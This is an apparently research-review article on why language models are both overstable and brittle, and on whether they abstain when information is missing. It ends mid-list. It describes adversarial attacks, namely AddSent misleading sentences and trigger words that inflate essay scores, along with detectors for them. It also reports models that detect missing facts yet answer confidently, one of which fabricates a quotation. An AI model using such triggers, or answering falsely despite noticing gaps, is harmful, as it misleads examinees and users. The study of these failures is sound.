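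A written trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, either. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on this. The models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. GPT-5 correctly identified more than 90% of the time which option a model had picked, based on its trace. When the researchers planted oddities in the options, such as "banana" among the aims of a scientific project, the models either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. These checks show that the traces are consistent with the answers, but not that the traces caused the answers.

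Changing the options is a more direct test. One question was which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out, which was the wrong answer. The cue in this item was shallow, and the fault lay with whoever wrote the options.

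None of this shows whether the models ignore the question when they have it. Testing that would require changing the question so that a different option becomes correct.

### Evidence that survives the objections

Some of the evidence does not depend on fragments. When Welbl and colleagues swapped names in complete questions, BERT often kept its old answer, even though it could respond "no answer".

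Welbl and colleagues ran a side experiment to measure how much the lack of a way to decline matters. With 32 replacements per question, the search succeeded on 70% of questions for a model trained on the first version of SQuAD and on 34% for one trained on SQuAD 2.0. The success rate therefore fell by about half when the model had both a way to decline and examples of when to do so. The researchers say the 70% is hard to interpret because the first model had no correct response available. The second model could have declined, so the 34% is stronger evidence of a fault, although some of the altered questions were invalid.

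Behavior on fragments can also be related to errors on ordinary inputs. Carter and colleagues found that, at every confidence threshold, sufficient subsets were smaller for photographs their networks misclassified than for photographs they classified correctly. The networks' lower confidence on the misclassified photographs cannot explain this. It should have made those subsets larger, because fewer pixels could be removed before confidence fell below the threshold. If behavior on fragments were only an accident of unfamiliar input, there would be little reason for it to be related to errors on complete images.

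Feng and colleagues' human readers were less accurate on the fragments, which is another reason to see the model's confidence as a fault, mainly in reading comprehension and entailment. However, words that do not justify an answer for a person may still be statistical evidence for the label.

Whether high confidence is a fault also depends on how people use it. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), a study of sentiment classifiers, used input reduction to look for the causes of errors. The method requires meaningful confidence on unseen input, and the study accepted the classifiers' probabilities as good enough because most of the reduced texts were interpretable. Outside research, a company might send out every answer with a confidence above 0.9 and have a person check the rest. It would then send out the answer to "did" unchecked. Feng and colleagues point out that users send incomplete text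 by accident, so a model can receive fragments even when nobody is searching for them.

### When a fragment is evidence of a fault

A confident prediction on a fragment is good evidence of a fault under these conditions:

- The remaining input does not support the prediction, by a standard other than the model's own output. The standard could be human performance, or the number of answers that are still possible.
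- The model had a way to express doubt, such as a "no answer" label or a more even spread of probability.
- The model is less confident in the same answer on an empty input and on random fragments of equal length. Otherwise the fault may be real, but the words in the fragment have little to do with it.
- The result does not depend on one way of removing words, and preferably it persists after training on masked text.

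To conclude that the model also ignores the missing words when they are present, one has to change those words in a complete text and see whether the prediction stays the same.

By these conditions, the question about the Broncos' practice site is better evidence than the question about Tesla. Deleting one word left two possible answers, and the network could have divided its probability between them, but its confidence hardly changed. Selection had little effect, because the search had removed only that word. For the Tesla question, the fragment "did" came at the end of a long search, and nobody reported the network's answer to a blank question.

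Feng and colleagues did not report how the network answers when the question names the Panthers, the other team in the paragraph. If it still gave the Broncos' practice site, it would be overstable. If it switched to the Panthers' site, it would be using the team's name when the question includes one, and the fault would be limited to its confidence when the name is missing.

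## How can one model be both overstable and brittle?

Suppose a sentiment classifier looks only for the word "superb". It starts at −0.5, adds 3 if the word is present, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function.

| Review | Correct label | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb | Positive | 0.92 | Right |
| The acting was not superb | Negative | 0.92 | Overstable |
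| The acting was magnificent | Positive | 0.38 | Brittle |

Both errors occur because the classifier depends on a word instead of on the judgment that the word usually expresses. Its prediction stays the same when an edit reverses the judgment but keeps the word, and changes when an edit replaces the word but keeps the judgment.

A single wrong prediction can count as either error. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the type of error depends on which input the prediction is compared with. Here, the classifier wrongly labels "The acting was not superb" as positive. This is overstability when compared with "The acting was superb", because the label should have changed but didn't. It is brittleness when compared with "The acting was not magnificent", which the classifier correctly labels negative, because both sentences should get the same label.

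### Misleading sentences in a paragraph

Jia and Liang observed this combination in reading comprehension. Their main program, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but does not answer it, so the correct answer stays the same. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program works as follows:

1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with others that have similar embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
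2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the correct one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and have three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

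The program then tries the remaining versions on the network and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The AddOneSent variant picks a version at random, without running the network. Two other variants add ten words that don't have to form a sentence. AddCommon searches for the most harmful combination of common English words, and AddAny can also use words from the question.

The table shows average F1 scores on 1,000 questions for the four networks that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

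| Added text | Four networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| A random misleading sentence (AddOneSent) | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| The worst of up to five sentences (AddSent) | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| Ten common words (AddCommon) | 46.1 | – |
| Ten common words or question words (AddAny) | 6.7 | – |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published models, which they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Choosing the worst sentence accounts for some of this drop, since the average with a random sentence was 46.6. It also explains most of the drop for people, who sometimes make an unrelated mistake when they get five chances.

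In one example, a paragraph said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. One network correctly answered "John Elway". After the program added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the network answered "Jeff Dean".

#### Why a changed answer can indicate overstability

Jia and Liang call this network overstable even though its answer changed. A hypothetical network that scores each sentence by how well it matches the question can show why. Changing "Super Bowl XXXIII" to "Champ Bowl XXXIV" makes a sentence irrelevant, so its score should fall sharply. If the score hardly falls, the matching step is overstable. The network's answer then changes whenever the irrelevant sentence scores higher than the right one. Real networks need not score sentences separately, but the example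 shows how overstability in one step can make the output brittle.

The errors fit this explanation well. When a network had been exactly right before the sentence was added and was wrong afterwards, its new answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. The networks also stayed correct more often when the question was short. For one of them, 32.7% of the questions it still answered correctly had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word in a short question removes a larger share of the words that could cause confusion.

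AddCommon fits this explanation less well. Its ten words don't form a statement that could pass for the answer, and the program doesn't take them from the question, yet the average score fell by almost 30 points. Some of the drop may come from common words that also occur in questions, but much of it looks like brittleness without overstability.

Jia and Liang also retrained one network on paragraphs with added sentences. Its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it reached only 39.2 when they used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The network had apparently replaced one narrow dependence with another by learning to ignore the last sentence and the fake answers used in training.

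### Separate tests for the two errors

*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reported finding no reading-comprehension dataset that tested for both errors. In *DuReader_robust*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) built one in Chinese from questions people had typed into the Baidu search engine. It includes about 1,200 paraphrased questions to test for brittleness and about 800 questions for overstability in Jia and Liang's sense. For the overstability questions, the passage contains a "trap", a phrase that shares many words with the question but is not the answer.

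BERT failed both kinds of test. It correctly chose opaque amber when asked whether clear or opaque amber was more expensive, but chose clear amber when asked which had the higher price. It also answered "hemp" to a trap question about the material used to wrap rice dumplings, although the passage described hemp as a common belief and said that the material really came from a palm tree.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

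| Model | Ordinary questions | Paraphrased questions | Trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7 | 53.3 | 16.8 |
| ERNIE 1.0 | 66.7 | 58.1 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 71.2 | 55.2 | 28.2 |

Tang and colleagues kept a trap question only if a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong, but they selected only half of the paraphrases in a similar way, so the low scores on trap questions do not show that overstability was the more common error. Still, BERT was not used in the selection and did just as badly on the traps, so the difficulty was not limited to the models used to choose them.

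Both errors varied with the number of shared words. All three models changed their answers more often when a paraphrase replaced more of the original words. The two smaller models also scored lower when the trap shared more words with the question. A model that matches words instead of meanings would behave this way, although heavily reworded questions may be harder for other reasons.

### Essay scores

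In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) measured both errors in the same three scoring models, using school essays written for eight different tasks. One model used BERT, and the other two, SkipFlow and MANN, were older designs.

One test of overstability deleted words from each essay, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked least important. With one word in four removed, the BERT scorer's agreement with human scores was still at least 95% of its original value, and SkipFlow and MANN tolerated more deletions. Putting the sentences in random order changed the scores by an average of 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for BERT, and about half of the changes were increases. Two experienced human raters who looked at samples of the altered essays agreed that the scores should have fallen, often because they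 could no longer understand the text.

To test for brittleness, Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words, called triggers, that would raise or lower the score of any essay they were added to. For example, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to the essays for one task raised SkipFlow's scores by half the scoring scale on average. The table shows the percentage of essays whose scores from the BERT scorer moved in the intended direction.

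| Essay task | Raised by 3 words | Lowered by 3 words | Raised by 20 words | Lowered by 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 53 | 83 | 61 |
| 4 | 89 | 31 | 94 | 49 |
| 6 | 66 | 27 | 95 | 59 |
| 7 | 55 | 77 | 88 | 89 |
| 8 | 46 | 61 | 61 | 89 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports that a few added words changed the scores of about 95% of essays. The percentages also don't show how large the changes were. The raters thought triggers should lower a score slightly, so the increases are more clearly errors than the decreases, some of which may have been reasonable.

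Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers treat an essay as an unordered collection of words, a few of which determine the score. This would explain both why most other words can be removed with little effect on the score and why adding an influential word changes it. The evidence is better for the two older scorers than for BERT, where integrated gradients attributed much of the score to technical markers at the boundaries of the text rather than to words.

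### How reducing one error can increase the other

If a model is both overstable and brittle because it relies on the wrong features of its input, correcting that reliance should reduce both errors. But researchers often try to reduce brittleness by making predictions harder to change, which can leave the model relying on the same features.

Suppose a model f is right about a text x and gives the same output for every text within a distance r of x. If a text x′ with a different correct answer also lies within that distance, then

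f(x′) = f(x) = o(x) ≠ o(x′),

where o is again the oracle. The model must be wrong about x′.

Choosing a smaller r may not avoid both problems. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest text with a different correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider the case where some text with the *same* correct answer as x is farther away than ε*. If r is smaller than ε*, the model may still change its prediction on that farther text. If r is at least ε*, the model is certain to be overstable on the nearest text with a different answer.

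This situation is common in language. If x is "The film was good" and distance is the number of replaced words, then "The film was bad" is at distance 1 and the paraphrase "The movie was excellent" is at distance 2. A model that gives the same prediction for every input within distance 2 of x covers the paraphrase, but it must also give that prediction for "The film was bad".

A better measure of distance would place each text closer to every text with the same answer than to any text with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had it could keep one example for each answer and classify every new text correctly by its nearest example.

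The argument applies only to stability imposed within a fixed distance, so it does not imply that every reduction in brittleness must increase overstability. The two errors can occur together, as they do in the "superb" classifier, and a perfect model would avoid both.

#### Handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on small images of handwritten digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep the correct label for 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within this limit to try to make them look like other digits. The network gave the original label for 96 of them but agreed with people on only 63, because people now saw a different digit in many of the images. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

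A network without any such protection agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images that they had relabeled, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks that other researchers had designed to resist small changes. An earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues also found that protected networks were more vulnerable than unprotected ones to changes that alter the label people give.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem if the altered images are unlike anything in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the dataset contains features that are too stable. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset and stays about the same when the image changes a lot, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

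#### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They call a brittle prediction "fickle" and an overstable one "obstinate". One of their examples shows both errors in a BERT model trained to recognize duplicate questions. The model correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a rewording. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" made it reject the match with 92.3% confidence. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness", the model still accepted the match, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

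Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then attacked each model with two searches. The first replaced any number of words with synonyms to try to change a correct prediction. The second replaced one word with an antonym and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on MNLI and on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora.

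| Model and dataset | Synonyms, normal training | Synonyms, synonym training | Antonyms, normal training | Antonyms, synonym training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 | 10.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 | 10.0 | 55.9 | 67.2 |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2 | 4.8 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9 | 4.9 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

In every row, the success rate fell by 14 to 26 percentage points for synonym attacks and rose by 5 to 11 for antonym attacks. The models became less brittle and, by this measure, more overstable.

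Some of the increase may be harmless, because an antonym does not always change the correct label. Chen and colleagues excluded the types of examples where the label was most likely to stay the same, but nobody checked each edited example. Some of the remaining edits surely left the correct label unchanged. A more stable model would keep its prediction on more of these examples, and the test would count each kept prediction as an error.

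The trade-off also depended on the training method and the type of edit. A different method also trains the model on examples that have fooled it. On MNLI, this lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 21.7% without making antonym attacks more successful. On QQP, both rates fell. When the researchers added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. When they trained models on synonyms and antonyms together, both types of attack succeeded less often than with normal training. The trade-off is therefore a risk of training against only one of the two errors.

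### Why a test needs both kinds of edit

A classifier that labels every text "positive" never changes its prediction, so it passes every test that checks whether predictions stay the same after paraphrases, typos or added noise. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that recognizes a paraphrase from one that ignores the text. A model with erratic outputs, meanwhile, can do well on a test that only checks whether predictions change after meaning-changing edits.

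A paired evaluation avoids this by applying both kinds of edit to the same texts. For example, two models, A and B, might both classify the same 100 texts correctly. Each text then gets one edit that preserves its meaning and one that changes it. The constant classifier, tested on 100 positive texts, serves as a comparison.

| | Constant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving edits: kept the prediction | 100 | 98 | 88 |
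| Meaning-changing edits: changed the prediction | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Meaning-changing edits: gave the new correct answer | 0 | 27 | 72 |
| Average of the first and third rows | 50 | 62.5 | 80 |
| Texts with both edits handled correctly | 0 | 25 to 27 | 60 to 72 |

The constant classifier ranks best and model B worst if we consider only the first row. The third row is needed because a changed prediction can still be wrong, as 8 of model B's 80 changed predictions were.

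The average is an improvement, but it still gives the constant classifier 50 points. That classifier scores zero if we instead count the texts for which a model handles *both* edits correctly. An exact count requires the results for each text, because the totals only give a range. Model B failed on 12 meaning-preserving edits and 28 meaning-changing ones, so it handled both edits correctly for 60 texts if the failures were all on different texts, and for 72 if they overlapped as much as possible.

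Averaging a model's robustness to synonym and antonym attacks can also hide a loss in one of them. For BERT on MNLI, synonym training raised the share of failed synonym attacks from 63.4% to 89.4% but lowered the share of failed antonym attacks from 42.5% to 36.7%. The average still rose from 52.9% to 63.0%. Researchers should report both figures alongside any combined score.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

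Average accuracy can hide brittleness even when every edit is of the same kind. *The Illusion of Robustness*, from July 2026, tested this on eight language models by putting about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of each question. Each model answered each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it. The models used no written reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

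Let Δᵢ be the change in accuracy on question i after adding the pseudo-words. The paper compares three measures over N questions:

- The change in average accuracy is (1/N) Σ Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel.
- Instability is (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|, in which they add up.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the tenth of the questions that suffered most.

If accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.7 on one question and falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on another, the average does not change, but the instability is 0.5. Repeated answers vary by chance, so the last two measures would be above zero even without any real effect. The paper subtracts an estimate of this noise. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

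| Model and dataset | Accuracy without added text | Change in average | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

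Grok's average barely moved, but its instability of 5.4 points implies gains of about 2.7 points on some questions and equal losses on others. Gemini had the highest instability, at 13.6 points, but its average also rose by 8.5 points, so it is a poor example of an effect hidden by the average.

GPT-4.1's low instability in the last row has the same explanation as the constant classifier's perfect score on paraphrases. The model answered only 3.8% of these questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much. The experiment also does not measure overstability, because no edit changed the correct answer.

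Written reasoning made the models more stable. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it did not remove the problem.

Dependence on the wrong words does not obviously explain these results, because the pseudo-words carried no evidence for any answer and the questions themselves stayed the same. The changes tended to be somewhat larger where a model was already uncertain, so the added text may have tipped some close decisions. Different models also changed their answers on different questions, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro. A current language model could therefore be overstable for one reason and brittle for another.

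### What an attacker gains

When a model relies on a few words, anyone who controls those words can influence its output in two ways. They can keep the words and change everything else, which can preserve a favorable result for a text that no longer deserves it. They can also change the result by adding or replacing only those words and leaving the rest of the text the same. A student could do the first by submitting a nearly meaningless essay that contains the right words, and the second by adding a trigger to an ordinary essay.

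Such attacks may require little access to the model. Jia and Liang misled all sixteen models with random sentences, which they chose without querying any model. Singla and colleagues compare their triggers to "cheat-codes", because once somebody has found a trigger, every test-taker can use it. About 80% of the triggers they tried also worked on essays for a different task.

A defense against one error can leave a model exposed to the other, so an attacker can exploit whichever is easier. Singla and colleagues proposed a separate detector for each error, one for words with an unusual influence on the score and one for text that a language model rates as improbable. In a small trial at a language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the scoring system. The detectors recognized most types of attack well, with an average F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of attacks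 caught with the share of alarms that were correct. For bad grammar and partial repetition of the question, the F1 score was only 0.48. Honest candidates also do both, so a detector cannot reject every essay that contains them.

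## Do models decline to answer when needed information is missing?

If a question depends on a fact the model does not have, the correct response is to abstain, and any definite answer is an error. Results on such questions are therefore easier to judge than results on fragments, provided that the model has a way to decline and the fact really is missing.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang created SQuAD 2.0 in 2018 to test whether reading comprehension models decline to answer when a paragraph doesn't contain the answer. They kept the answerable questions from the first version and had crowdworkers write unanswerable ones. The new questions resembled answerable ones, and each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph lists events at the University of Chicago, including a winter festival every January and a scavenger hunt every May, and the question asks what the university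 holds every February. A model that only looks for a yearly event will find several, but a model gets credit only for returning no answer.

Training on unanswerable questions taught BERT to decline, but it still kept its old answer after some name swaps. A model might also learn how crowdworkers phrase unanswerable questions instead of checking whether the paragraph contains the answer. SQuAD 2.0 covers only one reason to abstain, that the passage lacks the answer, but people ask language models questions that are unanswerable for many other reasons.

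### Six reasons not to answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They distinguish six situations in which a model should abstain:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| The question assumes something false | When did George Orwell write "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer"? |
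| The answer may have changed since training | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? |
| The answer depends on personal opinion | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| The context lacks a necessary fact | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science or engineering? |
| The user's intention is unclear | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

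Missing context is the clearest test of whether a model detects a gap in its input. In the example about Betty and James, the small model OLMo answered "Betty" and supported this with a fabricated quotation from the text about her plans.

Seventeen of the datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, came from earlier research. Kirichenko and colleagues made the other three by deleting everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. In one problem, this left only the question of how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground, with four possible speeds. The deleted text gave the ladder's length and the speed of its lower end.

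#### How a program recognized abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a free-text response as an abstention if it contained "I don't know", a request for clarification, a correction of a false assumption or an answer with suitable caveats. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a test sample.

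That sample was small, since the annotators labeled 300 responses and the researchers used half of them to develop the judge. The responses came from two ordinary models, so the figure does not measure how well the judge handles responses from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The judge's instructions also included the correct label for each question, which could have influenced its decisions.

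The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Averaged over the datasets, recall ranged from 43% to 71% across the 20 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. It was nearly perfect on some datasets and very low on others. Most models abstained on questions that nobody can answer, but recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

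Larger models were not noticeably better at abstaining. Recall was 66%, 64% and 68% for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on answerable questions was also a poor predictor of abstention, since two of the most accurate models were among the worst at abstaining.

A model that refused every question would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, which means few abstentions were needless. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. Some of the failures therefore came from default behavior that an instruction could change.

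### A missing option and a missing fact

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, appears to show even lower rates of abstention, but it removed the correct option from each question instead of information needed to answer it. The study took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model counted as abstaining if it chose this option.

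The table shows percentages for four of the five models. A confident error is a wrong choice that the model gave a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Model | Correct on the original questions | Abstained after the change | Confident errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 23.8 | 76.0 |

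(The fifth model, Llama 3, abstained on 15.6% of the questions, but its other figures are inconsistent, with more confident errors than errors.)

Even the best model abstained in fewer than 40% of cases. GPT-5 was the most accurate on the original questions but abstained only about half as often as GPT-4o. It was less confident, however, and made fewer than a quarter of its wrong choices with high confidence.

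However, the facts in these questions were complete. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the options are vitamins A, D and K and "insufficient information". The answer is vitamin C, so the correct response would be "none of these", which is not offered. Someone who knows how such tests work would see "insufficient information" as the least bad option, but it is literally false. A model that can answer the question may be more likely to reject that option than one that cannot, which could help to explain GPT-5's low rate.

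The study is therefore better evidence that models choose a wrong option when no right one is available than that they overlook missing facts. MediQ tests the latter more directly, because it removes the patient's details. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also never offered "insufficient information" alongside a correct option, so they could not measure needless refusals, and a model that always chose that answer would have scored perfectly.

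In a separate test, they left the options intact and added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The models' accuracy and confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings removed no facts and didn't change the correct answers, so the models were right to keep the same answers.

### The effect of reasoning training

One might expect reasoning to help a model notice that something is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

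| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

Accuracy rose slightly, but abstention fell by 28 and 20 percentage points, which average to the "24%" that the paper reports. Abstention also got worse on mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or declined.

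How developers reward models may explain part of this. Reasoning models often learn by reinforcement learning, where a model produces several responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If every training question has an answer, and a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect such an effect, but when they tested models saved at successive stages of training, the reinforcement stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. Imitating confident solutions may matter as well, since DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the output of a larger reasoning model.

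OpenAI's o1 abstained more often than some other reasoning models. Its recall was 66%, similar to that of the ordinary models, and about 95% on grade-school mathematics problems with missing context.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general pattern in six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, whereas the reasoning versions did worse.

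They also tested people on 24 of the questions and analyzed the responses of 83 participants. People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, and more reliably than the reasoning models did. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more when information was missing, though the evidence for this difference was weak. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before doing anything else. The models had only a general warning that information might be missing.

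### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that information is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. s1.1 did the latter on the ladder problem. In its reasoning, it wrote that the problem gave neither the ladder's length nor any other speed. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 meters, worked backwards from the options and chose one. Some of this may have been deliberate guessing, because the problem offered four options and no way to decline, but s1.1 gave its final answer without any sign of uncertainty.

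In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models mention missing information in their written reasoning but answer anyway. They used a language model to check both the reasoning and the final answer. The questions came from a set of mathematics problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including the medical one.

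DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected missing information in 45.3% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Each model therefore answered about 60% of the questions in which it had detected missing information.

Failing to notice the missing information was still the more common problem. The reasoning did not mention it for 54.7% of the questions with the DeepSeek model and 47.1% with the Qwen model. If these models had abstained whenever their reasoning mentioned the gap, they would have abstained on only about half of the questions.

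### Signals inside the network

A model's internal representations may contain something that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of missing information in the internal representations of six open models. They trained a probe to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones using the representation at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

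A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

How well a probe worked on another dataset depended mainly on why the questions were unanswerable:

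- Between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97.
- Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, it was 0.77 to 0.90.
- Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the layer of the network.
- From one set of questions that nobody can answer to one of the mathematics sets, it was 0.46 to 0.57, or roughly chance.

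The last result does not prove that networks represent the two kinds of question differently. The unanswerable questions came from different sources than the answerable ones, so a simple classifier could separate them by their words alone, with an AUROC of 0.94. After the researchers removed what such a classifier could predict, transfer to mathematics improved in some models. They regard the issue as unresolved.

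The MuSiQue result is harder to attribute to wording. Each question appears twice, once with all the necessary paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by a similar paragraph that lacks the needed fact. A classifier based on words did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, but the probes still distinguished the two versions.

#### What the signal implies

If a probe can detect that a needed fact is missing and the model answers anyway, the omission must have changed the model's internal representation without determining its answer. The model's output is then overstable. This fault would differ from failing to process the relevant part of the input, and would resemble what the word-order probes suggested about BERT.

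But this is an inference, because a probe can find information that the model does not use to answer. A stronger test would alter the signal inside the network and check whether the model then abstains. Kamiński and colleagues, who describe their results as correlational, planned such a test but did not run it.

#### Using the signal to stop an answer

Kamiński and colleagues tried replacing the model's answer with a refusal whenever the probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the question was unanswerable. To test whether the signal carried over to new datasets, they always trained the probe on datasets other than the one being tested.

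Without the gate, four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters responded correctly to between 32% and 43% of the questions, counting both correct answers and justified refusals. The gate raised this by 15 to 21 percentage points, to between 52% and 61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did better than the gate, at 58% to 66%.

The gate's main weakness was its threshold. For the two models the researchers examined more closely, it blocked 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions. Half of the mathematics problems were answerable, so the gate must have blocked at least 88% of those, even if it blocked every unanswerable one. The probe could rank questions within a new dataset, but the score that separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones had shifted.

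In a conversation, a model can ask for the missing fact instead of refusing. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task's requirements one at a time. Probes trained on single questions mostly failed here, so the researchers trained new ones on other conversations. When the gate fired, the model asked a clarifying question, and the user supplied the relevant requirement.

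Between 74% and 88% of the gate's interruptions came while information was still missing, compared with 54% to 58% of random interruptions. Yet the gate improved the final result for only two of the four models and made it worse for one. Even perfect detection of missing information would have raised success by at most another eight percentage points, because the models often failed to make good use of the clarification.

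### Training models to abstain

Gu and colleagues trained their two reasoning models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Their method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, has two stages:

1. The model learns a fixed format from 1,091 examples. It lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.
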